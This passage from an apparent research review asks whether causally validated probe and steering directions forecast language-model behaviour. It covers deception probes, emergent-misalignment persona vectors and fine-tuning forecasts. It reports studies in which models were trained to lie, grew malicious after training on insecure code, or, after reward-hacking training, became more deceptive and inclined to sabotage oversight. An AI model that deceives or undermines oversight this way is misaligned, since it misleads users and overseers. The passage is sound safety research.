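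This is only weak evidence that the signal has no causal role. Three of the directions had six test tasks each, so one task could move the success rate by 17 percentage points. The pushes were also very small, and their effects lasted about 32 tokens. Kirin also notes that the steering directions came from older probes, so no steering test used the probe that scored 0.758.

### Medical questions that a model can usually answer

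In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) ran much larger steering tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice medical exam questions. Liu sampled ten answers to each question and, if at least six were right, labeled the wrong ones "overthinking", because the model could usually answer the question but had reasoned its way to a wrong option.

A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. The abstract describes the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, but the results section reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3% and an AUROC of 0.672. Distinguishing overthinking from correct answers was easier, at 81.5%.

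Liu tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. They included differences of means, probe weights, several layers at once, subspaces with up to five dimensions, and directions taken from the end of the prompt. Steering aimed at the type of failure detected changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −2.8 to 2.4. Steering with a refusal direction changed refusals as expected, so the code worked. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, but it didn't correct enough wrong answers to offset the right ones it made wrong.

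Some edits clearly affected accuracy. Steering along the component that the failure types share lowered it by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points. The overthinking direction therefore passed an ablation test, but it failed a narrower test because steering along it did not correct errors.

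Liu proposes that the direction overlaps heavily with activity the model needs for the task, so edits along it also disturb good reasoning. Liu considers the data equally consistent with the model needing the direction itself to reason correctly.

The activations still had some predictive value. A separate correctness probe, applied to finished answers, scored 0.716 on held-out answers sampled the same way as its training data. It scored 0.610 (interval 0.577 to 0.642) on the test questions, where Liu sampled answers with much less randomness. The best of five uncertainty measures computed from a single run scored 0.569. If the model withheld the 40% of answers the probe rated lowest, accuracy on the rest would be 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points. Asking the model for its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt also made its answers less accurate.

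### Steering that did reduce errors

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, had more success with steering. They used 200 TruthfulQA questions to find a correctness direction for each of six models, then steered each model on the other 617. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate fell between the strongest push toward incorrect answers and the strongest push toward correct ones. A negative number means errors rose.

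| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction reduced errors in every model, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. The size of the effect in any one model is less certain. With 617 questions, the standard error of such a difference is nearly 3 points if the two runs are independent. In Gemma, both control directions had larger effects than the learned one, with the opposite sign. The full range also includes steering that made the models worse. For Qwen2-7B, steering lowered the error rate from 0.56 to 0.52 at best, so the actual improvement was about 4 points.

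Cho and colleagues scored each reply by whether it shared more words with the reference set's correct answers or its incorrect ones, so some of the effect could be a change in wording. It is also unclear why steering worked here and not on the medical questions. TruthfulQA needs only short factual replies, so a small shift may be enough to favor one available answer over another. A medical question requires several steps of reasoning, and the same shift has to suit every step.

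The steering results did not mean that probes from the same questions would work elsewhere. Trained on TruthfulQA alone, probes for eight models had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question-answering datasets. Four of those models are also in the steering table:

| Model | Steering effect on TruthfulQA | AUROC on other datasets | After training on several datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
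| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 0.648 | 0.799 |

Four models are too few to estimate a relation between steering and transfer. But in Qwen2-1.5B, a probe transferred at little better than chance even though steering worked well on the original questions. As with the truth and deception probes, more varied training data made a large difference.

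Most of these scores also come from tests on answers that the researchers supplied. In a test on CommonsenseQA with Qwen2-7B, detection scored 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own. The lower score is the relevant one for forecasting behavior.

None of these three studies compared a causally validated measure with a correlational one on the same new data, so they don't show which kind forecasts better. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for predicting correct answers by training the same probe at different sites.

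### How a signal can forecast without causing anything

A signal and a behavior can share an upstream cause. Suppose half the puzzles in a test are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones right and 50% of the hard ones. Some internal feature marks each puzzle as easy or hard, but the model makes no use of the mark. Of the correct answers, 64% come from easy puzzles, compared with 17% of the wrong ones. Counting ties as half, the mark predicts correctness with an AUROC of

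0.64 × 0.83 + ½ × (0.64 × 0.17 + 0.36 × 0.83) = 0.74.

Changing the mark would not improve any answer, because the puzzle would be as hard as before. The mark also would not help anyone choose between two answers to the same puzzle.

The mark's AUROC depends on the mix of easy and hard puzzles. If only 10% are easy, it falls to 0.57, even though the mark is still accurate and the model performs as well as before on each kind. If all the puzzles are hard, it falls to 0.5. This may partly explain why Kirin's probe scored lower on the second set of puzzles, which left out the easiest level.

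A difficulty signal might still be useful if the model could act on it. With two attempts per puzzle, adding a second loop raised the looped model's solve rate on 50 held-out puzzles from 38% to 84%. Kirin therefore trained a probe to predict from the prompt how many loops each puzzle needed, and gave more loops to puzzles with higher predictions. This did not clearly beat randomly assigning the same numbers of loops at any of 19 budgets.

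Another possible shared cause is whatever makes a model rush. It could leave a trace in the model's early activations and also lead to an error. Editing the trace would not necessarily slow the model down.

A signal can also be a consequence of the error. Liu read the activation at the last token of a finished answer, after the reasoning had already gone wrong. At the end of the prompt, the probe for overthinking scored only 54.4%, where chance was 50%. A signal that forms during the answer can help someone decide whether to trust the answer, but adding that signal from the start does not reproduce or undo the process that produced it.

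These explanations suggest when such a signal will survive a shift. If a cause u affects both the signal c and the behavior y, and the relations are linear, then

corr(c, y) = corr(c, u) × corr(u, y),

provided that nothing else links c and y. The signal keeps its value as long as both correlations on the right hold up. It loses value if new inputs affect c for reasons unrelated to u, or if the model starts to fail for other reasons. As in the toy case, such a signal can forecast better than a noisy reading of the mediator if the shift is mild.

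Liu's overthinking signal partly transferred to other subjects. A probe trained on medical questions and tested without retraining on science and mathematics questions had a balanced accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 70.0% for a probe trained on the new subjects. Steering failed on these subjects too. On 300 questions, targeted steering left accuracy unchanged, and steering along the shared component lowered it by 7 points.

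Kirin reports a clearer failure. Probes trained to rank finished candidate answers by quality worked across closely related versions of the looped model, but scored only 0.35 to 0.48 at predicting which of the model's own sampled answers were correct. This second test had only 16 questions.

### When the training data cannot separate two signals

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a task in which a truth probe fails completely after a shift. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and flip when reporting to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either.

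Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied on every rival trial in the test. The ally-trained probe's average AUROC for detecting the true bit on rival trials was 0.006 across three training runs, so it ranked them almost perfectly backward. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the model still contained the information, although this probe also had about twice as many training examples.

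A score far below chance sounds like a total failure, but it depends on what the probe should predict. With only two possible answers, the prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth. The same scores therefore predict the prescribed answer with an AUROC of

1 − 0.006 = 0.994.

The model always gave the prescribed answer to rivals, so the probe predicted the model's answers almost perfectly even though it failed as a truth detector.

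Two other models in the experiment learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Their probes, trained on ally trials, still tracked the true bit on rival trials, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969, but this did not help predict the answers, which no longer depended on the bit.

A steering test on ally trials would probably not have shown whether the probe was tracking the model's representation of the bit or its choice of answer, because changing either one would change the same reply. To tell them apart, a researcher has to include trials in which the bit and the answer differ, whether the researcher is reading activations or changing them.

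### When steering works and removal doesn't

Steering and ablation can also disagree about the same direction. In April 2026, an independent researcher posted a comparison of using a direction to detect a behavior, using it to steer the behavior, and removing it (ablation) to see whether the behavior declined. The post covers refusal and sycophancy in four model families, using directions computed by difference of means and by logistic regression. The study is small and has not been peer reviewed.

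According to the post, every direction could steer the behavior, and every one detected it with an AUROC of at least 0.91. The results for removal were much less uniform. The main table covers three of the families:

| Model and behavior | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Behavior declined | Behavior declined |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Behavior rose by 3 points | Behavior declined |
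| Llama-3, sycophancy | Behavior declined | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Test failed (AUROC 0.49) | Test failed at three of four checkpoints |

Mistral's AUROC of 0.49 is no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every direction detected its behavior well. The figure may come from a different checkpoint. For Mistral, at least, the failed removal shows little about how prediction differs from causation, because the direction didn't predict the behavior either.

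Neither the difference of means nor logistic regression consistently found the causal direction. For refusal in Gemma, logistic regression succeeded and the difference of means failed. The reverse was true for sycophancy in Llama.

The researcher's explanation is that a direction can mix a causal component with a confound, such as formality or sentence length. Steering along such a direction could then work even when removing it does not. Suppose the behavior depends on how far the activation extends along a direction a, and the mixed direction is r = 0.3a + 0.95q, where q is a confound perpendicular to a. All three directions have length 1, up to rounding. Steering along r with strength α moves the activation by 0.3α along a, so a large enough α will change the behavior.

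Removal can take away only what is already there. If the activation extends s along a and k along q, its extent along a after removing r is

s − 0.3 × (0.3s + 0.95k) = 0.91s − 0.29k.

When k is zero, 91% of the causal component remains. When k is negative, removal increases the causal component, and if k is large enough in magnitude, the behavior can become more common. This would match the wrong-signed result in Gemma, although the calculation doesn't show that this caused it.

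Passing only the steering test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the push can be much larger than any natural variation along the direction, and a monitor relies on that natural variation. But the post reports detection only on held-out data of the same general kind, so it doesn't show whether directions that passed the removal test would forecast better in a new setting.

### Features a probe reads and features a model uses

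In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a single truth probe into components to see which ones affected the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". They decomposed its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, in this case 16,384.

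One ranking ordered the features by how strongly each feature's direction d_i aligned with the probe's weights w, measured by the size of w·d_i. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how much a small change in the feature would affect the answer. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, far more than the 0.61 expected by chance, but 88 of the probe's top 100 were not in the top 100 by gradient.

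To ablate a set of features S, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted their contributions from the activation h:

h′ = h − Σ f_i d_i, summed over the features in S,

where f_i is how active feature i is. Removing features from both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Sets of the same size that were high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and random sets flipped 1%. The output was a valid "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from a breakdown in the model's replies.

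Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own reading the most, with a relative shift of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for removing the shared features. A monitor's score can therefore change a lot while the model's behavior changes little.

The contrast is smaller in the more careful tests. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half, ablating shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and ablating probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The shared features should also have some advantage because the model's sensitivity to them was one of the two criteria for choosing them.

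Results from another way of selecting features make the finding a weaker warning against probes than the paper's title implies. This method chose features by how much they contributed to the probe's score on actual inputs, which depends on both their alignment with the probe and their activity, without using the model's gradients. Removing 16 of these features flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 13% for the 16 shared features. Removing a feature that aligns closely with the probe but is rarely active does little. Much of the difference between what the probe read and what the model used may therefore come from how the first ranking measured what the probe read.

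This experiment identifies features that change answers, but it does not measure whether those features predict deceptive answers better on a new task. Keeping only the shared features might remove correlates that fail after a shift, but it might also discard probe-only features that still help predict deception without affecting the output. Testing this would require training one classifier on each group, freezing both and comparing them on new data.

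### When a null result means little

Researchers have long removed information from models to test whether the models use it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues removed information that probes had identified and measured the effect on the model's behavior. As Tiwari and colleagues recount, the study found that a probe's performance need not correlate with how important the information is to the task.

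Tiwari and colleagues also cite work by Canby and colleagues (2025), who require such interventions to be complete, removing all of the targeted property, and selective, leaving unrelated information intact. An incomplete removal may have no effect because the model is using what remains, and an unselective one may have an effect because it also removed something else.

It is hard to remove a signal completely by deleting directions one at a time. Cho and colleagues repeatedly found and removed a direction that predicted correctness. After 32 rounds, the remaining activations still predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.75 in the three largest models tested. Another method lowered the AUROC to chance by removing a single direction, trained specifically to make correctness hard to predict. A null result from the first method would therefore be much weaker evidence than one from the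 second.

Neither test shows what the models need to answer correctly, because Cho and colleagues measured only how well a classifier could detect correctness afterward. They call the direction necessary, but they showed only that it was necessary for detection. Their distributed alignment search has the same limitation, because it looked for swaps that would flip a classifier's prediction. Of their three interventions, only steering acted on the models' replies.

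Jayabahu's game shows why removing one probe's direction can leave the same information available along another. In four reward-trained models, the final-layer direction trained on ally trials and the one trained on both kinds of trial had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59. Removing the first direction from the second would leave 81% to 85% of the second's length. If removing only the ally-trained direction did not change behavior, the model might therefore still be using the bit.

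In some of the positive results, the intervention may have affected more than the signal being tested. On the medical questions, removing the overthinking direction reduced accuracy, but Liu found that the direction overlapped with activity needed for the task. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model needed the information about overthinking or something else along the same direction.

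The truth-probe ablations raise a similar doubt. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy, which was 40% before the intervention, did not rise. Tiwari and colleagues think the features carry evidence of truth, so removing them makes "True" less likely. But the same pattern would appear if some of the features simply made the word "True" more likely, whether or not the statement was true. Testing the features with other answer words would help distinguish these explanations.

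Even complete and selective removal of a signal may have no visible effect because of self-repair. A null result can also reflect low statistical power or a weak intervention. Kirin's null results come from a handful of tasks and very small interventions, so they don't rule out a substantial causal effect. Liu's are harder to dismiss because they come from 1,273 questions and larger interventions that changed many answers, but they apply only to fixed linear edits. When Liu trained a small nonlinear network to edit the activations instead, it corrected 140 answers and spoiled 104, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points.

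## Forecasting character traits after fine-tuning

The measures discussed so far mostly predict what a model will do while its weights stay fixed. Developers often change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They want to know beforehand whether the data will make the model flattering or malicious, for example. Predicting this requires the most extrapolation from causal evidence, because that evidence comes from the weights before fine-tuning.

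Training on bad examples in one narrow area can produce bad behavior in many others, so reading the training data is not always enough to forecast a model's traits. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

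A common explanation is that the model can already imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes the bad examples more probable, and the character then appears in other contexts too. If that is right, a direction that represents the character might help predict how fine-tuning on a dataset will change the model.

### From contrasting prompts to a trait direction

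*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, uses directions of this kind. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the method, researchers prompt a model to show a trait and to suppress it, then take the difference, v, between the mean activations in the two cases.

Steering then tests whether adding v produces the trait. *PERSONA* (2026) runs this test on held-out questions, with GPT-4.1-mini scoring each reply from 0 to 100. For inventiveness, the score rose from 42.3 at strength −1 to 63.3 without steering, 88.4 at strength 1 and 96.1 at strength 2. Traits that conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, were hard to steer even at high strengths.

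Some of these directions keep working after much more training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted working vectors from OLMo-3 after about 0.22% of its training tokens, and they still steered the finished chat model. However, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method yields no direction for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model can supply one. The paper leaves open whether its map of traits holds after fine-tuning.

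A developer can project the activation onto v at the end of a prompt, to predict the trait in the coming reply. After fine-tuning, the developer can project the shift that training caused:

shift = Δ·v,

where Δ is the fine-tuned model's average activation minus the original model's on the same texts. The developer can also run the original model over the training data before any fine-tuning and compare the average projection with that of reference text. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, describe *Persona Vectors* as screening training data with a metric of this sort, the projection difference.

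Only the measurement of the training data forecasts what a model will become. The shift can be measured only after training, when anyone can also test the model by asking it questions. Measuring the shift can still be worthwhile if it reveals traits that the questions miss.

For any of these uses, a high correlation with the measured trait would show that the direction is informative. To show that steering validation improves the forecast, researchers would have to find that the validated direction forecasts better than one that separates the two sets of prompts equally well but fails the steering test.

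### One dataset, before and after training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made real forecasts from training data in *From Data to Behavior*, but without using a trait direction. Training on one of their datasets makes Qwen3-14B, an open model, express a stronger liking for pandas. Human annotators and language models had screened the examples, which appear unrelated to pandas.

1. Run the original model on the training examples and record the activation at the last token of each.
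2. Average these activations to get a single vector h for each layer.
3. Ask the original model for its favorite animal while adding the vector at every layer, x′ = x + αh.
4. Sample ten answers to each version of the question. The share that mention pandas is the prediction.

The original model named pandas in 13.4% of answers. With the vector added, it did so in 25.8%. After actual fine-tuning, the figure was 30.0%. Results for the other three datasets were less close:

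| Favorite | Original model | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in three of four cases and its size in two. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also lowered the preference for New York City, to 0.8%, so some effect of training itself overwhelmed any effect of the dataset's content.

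The choice of strength α is a more serious problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues took "the best result" over strengths from 0 to 8 as their prediction. If "best" meant closest to the outcome, they used the outcome to choose the forecast. In their Reagan experiments, predictions at positive strengths ranged from 0% to 21.4%, depending on the strength and the number of examples averaged.

The method correctly predicted that all four datasets would make Qwen3-14B less safe, but it ranked them in the wrong order. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time. The predicted rates were higher for the two sets of ordinary instructions (52.10% and 47.25%) than for secure and insecure code (45.05% and 44.85%). After training, both code models gave unsafe answers more often (47.85% and 45.40%) than both instruction models (44.85% and 41.85%), so a developer using the predictions to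 pick the safest dataset would have picked one of the two least safe.

Wang, Xu and colleagues included baselines. A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge both predicted no bias, and adding random vectors gave 1.7% for pandas, well below the original rate. However, a random vector is a weak baseline. They did not test a vector that correlates strongly with the bias but fails to steer, nor did they first validate a direction and then use readings of it to forecast. As in Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation, the forecast comes from the intervention itself.

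Some evidence suggests that harmless-looking data can carry a trait in its activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained a student model on number sequences written by a teacher with a particular trait. During training, the student's activations moved steadily along the teacher's trait vector, while the similarity between that vector and the activations of a student trained on neutral sequences stayed near 0.1. This was measured during training, so it helps explain how trait forecasts could work but isn't itself a forecast.

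### Having a language model rate the data

An ordinary language model may be able to find a visible flaw in a dataset without access to activations. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given misbehavior, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would.

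Asking leading language models directly for forecasts worked poorly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. A more structured system reached 0.801. GPT-5 first inspects the dataset and writes a report on any corrupting patterns. A language model then rates how coherently the data push toward each misbehavior, and the highest rating across all misbehaviors measures how broadly the data push. For each misbehavior, a logistic regression combines its own rating and the highest rating with how often the misbehavior emerged in earlier experiments and how often the original model already shows it.

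The test was demanding in that both the datasets and the five target models were new, and the targets were stronger than the 12 models used for fitting. Fine-tuning increased the misbehavior in about 22% of test cases. The system's Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.134, compared with about 0.172 for always forecasting 22%. However, the outcomes came from multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how the models behave in open conversation.

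An activation-based forecast should beat this system before anyone concludes that activations provide special insight. Because many of their target models are proprietary, Chen, Lee and colleagues did not test any forecaster that reads activations. The two approaches may also suit different data, since activations helped with the panda examples, in which GPT-4o detected nothing.

### When the same data produce different models

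Drake and Eberstadt found a case where any forecast made from the training data alone should fail. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways: full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and LoRA, which trains small additions to them. With LoRA at low ranks (the smallest additions), 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% with full fine-tuning.

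The activations also moved in opposite directions along the misalignment direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.17 for the smallest LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Because both runs started from the same model and data, projecting the training data beforehand could not have distinguished the two models, as projecting the shift after training did.

The direction had passed causal tests in Qwen2.5. Adding it to a related model that shared only its pretraining made 2.83% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Ablating it in a model trained on overtly bad data cut misalignment from 21% to 10%. But steering away from it during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%, an increase that random directions did not cause.

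Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction helps only when the persona is a shortcut to learning the task, and backfires when it is part of a more distributed solution. A simpler possibility is that when steering suppresses the trait during training, the weights have to shift further toward it to fit the bad examples, and that extra shift remains once steering stops. *Persona Vectors* uses the same mechanism in reverse, steering toward unwanted traits during training to reduce them. Under either explanation, a developer can't predict the effect of steering a direction during training just from knowing what the direction does when the model runs.

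Drake and Eberstadt also ranked four harmful datasets by how much the persona direction mattered to the training loss, and this matched their ranking by how much misalignment each dataset produced. A random ranking would match one time in 24. They call this ranking prospective, but they measured the direction's importance in models already fine-tuned.

Nadaf has perhaps the strongest causal evidence for a structure found before fine-tuning. A misalignment direction computed by comparing different replies can reflect their content or style, a risk that *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes for its own direction. To avoid this, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations defined a small subspace. Removing it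 from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace had no effect. Adding it to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

Nadaf did not use this subspace for the paper's forecast, however. That came from the first step of training:

R = ∇M · u,

where M is how strongly the model prefers a misaligned answer over an aligned one, ∇M is how M responds to each weight, and u is the first weight update from the dataset. Across groups of prompts, R correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how much the preference later moved. Much of this was a matter of some prompts being easier to move than others, whatever the training data. The update from harmless chat even aligned with the misaligned preference slightly better than the update from insecure code did.

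The forecast also did not hold for the models' written answers. R was higher for the insecure framing than for the educational framing of the same code. But after training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational models.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned some copies of the model on wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and others on correct answers. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 2.1 million features and ranked the features by how much their activity rose after training on wrong answers.

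They steered the original model with the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of replies incoherent. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open-weight models. Steering those models with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

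The change in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated misaligned from aligned GPT-4o models. This change was measured after training, and selection contributed to the result because the ranking favored features that rose in nine of the misaligned models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues number features by rank, and this one is number 10, so nine features rose more. None of those nine made the final ten in the steering test. They are close to the comparator this question needs, but the main results do not show how well they separate the models. They may also rise after training on correct answers and so fail to separate the models. In that case, steering would have helped pick the right feature, although comparing against the aligned models would have picked it too.

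Using the feature as an early warning comes closer to forecasting. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed wrong answers into correct ones, the feature's activity rose substantially at 5% wrong answers, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment became measurable at 25% wrong answers for health and 75% for code. The rise was therefore an early sign of what more data of the same kind would do. It did not predict the 5% model's measured misalignment, and the result has no accompanying false-alarm rate.

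A model trained to cheat on coding problems provides more persuasive evidence. It also scored zero on the main misalignment test, and the feature was again more active in it. On other tests, the model was more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A feature selected for one kind of misbehavior therefore detected a model with another kind, though this is only one example.

### Directions in four model families

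Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned small Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Ministral models on the same insecure code. The direction in each model is the average activation after fine-tuning minus the average before, so it can be computed only after training. The paper measures behavior by counting replies that contain code or refer to insecure code. This is a narrow measure of misalignment, and even replies to harmless questions contributed to the count.

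Syed subtracted each direction during a run and compared the effect with that of subtracting random, orthogonal and wrong-layer directions of the same length. A direction counted as specific if subtracting it reduced the number of replies with code at least about twice as much as subtracting any of these controls did. The table gives the number of replies with code.

| Model | 115 main prompts, before → after steering | 12 off-domain tasks, before → after steering |
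|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 70 → 32 | 9 → 3 |
| Llama | 83 → 32 | 7 → 1 |
| Gemma | 49 → 28 | 5 → 1 |
| Ministral | 55 → 17 | 3 → 0 |

Three of the four directions were specific on the main prompts. Gemma's was borderline because one random direction came too close, though three others did not. The 12 off-domain tasks, on topics such as deception, manipulation and power-seeking, were not used to find the directions or set the strength. Steering also worked on those tasks, but Syed reports no control directions for them, so only the main prompts provide evidence that the effect is specific.

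Used as a detector, each direction separated activations before and after fine-tuning with 99.6% accuracy, but this accuracy doesn't predict how badly a model will behave. It was the same in all four families, while the share of replies with code ranged from 37% to 66%. Gemma had by far the largest standardized gap in activations (614, against 19 for Llama) and the fewest replies with code.

A Qwen model fine-tuned on secure code showed no separation, which Syed takes as proof that the direction reflects the content of the training data. The lack of separation is surprising, since fine-tuning on any data would normally shift the activations somewhat.

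Syed also mapped directions from one model family into another. Six of the 12 mapped directions reduced code replies substantially, by as many as 46, but random or orthogonal directions did about as well. Syed suggests that the target models were simply sensitive to being disturbed. Mapped directions could still detect fine-tuning, which allows a rough version of the missing comparison. The table leaves out mappings into Gemma because their accuracy estimates are too uncertain to use.

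| Mapped direction | Detection accuracy | Fewer replies with code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | 77% | 46 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 77% | 43 |
| Qwen to Ministral | 72% | 25 |
| Gemma to Llama | 87% | 23 |
| Gemma to Ministral | 90% | 20 |
| Ministral to Llama | 92% | 13 |
| Ministral to Qwen | 85% | 1 |
| Llama to Qwen | 75% | 0 |
| Llama to Ministral | 80% | 0 |

The six directions that changed behavior averaged 82.5% accuracy at telling two sets of activations apart, and the three that did not averaged 80%. The two with the largest effects on behavior were among the less accurate. A developer who kept only the directions that changed behavior would have gained very little accuracy. But nine directions are too few for a firm conclusion, and telling two sets of activations apart is much easier than forecasting a trait.

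### Forecasts without a validated direction

Once a model has been through fine-tuning, its behavior on the training topic may be enough to predict its behavior elsewhere. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured the same trait in others. The two rates follow a line after a transformation:

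Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy. This forecast needs a trained model, but so does projecting the shift onto a persona vector, and it uses no activations.

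The slope b depends on which layers the training changes. For models trained on bad medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, b was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. If unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 84%, unsafe do-it-yourself answers would rise from 16% to about 36% with the steeper slope and about 27% with the shallower one.

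Steering did not show this pattern. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layer where a direction had the greatest causal effect was therefore a poor predictor of how far training at that layer would spread the behavior.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested directions that had not been validated or chosen for any trait. They recorded the model's activations on each question before narrow fine-tuning and projected them onto 150 randomly picked activations. A regression on the squared projections explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to those questions were. They fitted the regression to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it can forecast how aligned that model's answers to new questions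 will be, but not the effect of fine-tuning on a new dataset.

Zhang and colleagues did not test a steering-validated direction on the same task. It would be impressive if a single persona vector predicted as well as their regression, which could draw on 150 projections. But their result means that prompt activations can predict alignment after fine-tuning without any causal evidence about the directions they are projected onto.

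## Attention heads with backups

Removing part of a language model often doesn't remove the behavior that the part produces, because other parts make up for the loss. This self-repair, which researchers have studied mainly in attention heads, makes ablation results harder to interpret. It can also make them a poor guide to how well a measure will forecast behavior.

At each token, an attention head mixes information from earlier tokens in proportion to the weights it gives them, and adds the result to that token's activation. GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Since the heads all add to a shared activation, researchers can estimate how much each one directly contributes to the logit, or score, of a possible next token.

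### Heads that take over

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small chooses between two names at the end of a sentence. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John hands a drink to someone, the sentence should end with "Mary". Huang and colleagues later altered this task, which is called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small assigns the right name a higher probability than the other 99.3% of the time. Much of this difference comes from three "name mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

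Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about three unrelated names. The gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5%, because eight other heads took over. Four of these backup heads had already resembled name movers before the ablation, while the rest had copied both names or the wrong one. Anyone who judged by this ablation alone would think the name movers hardly mattered.

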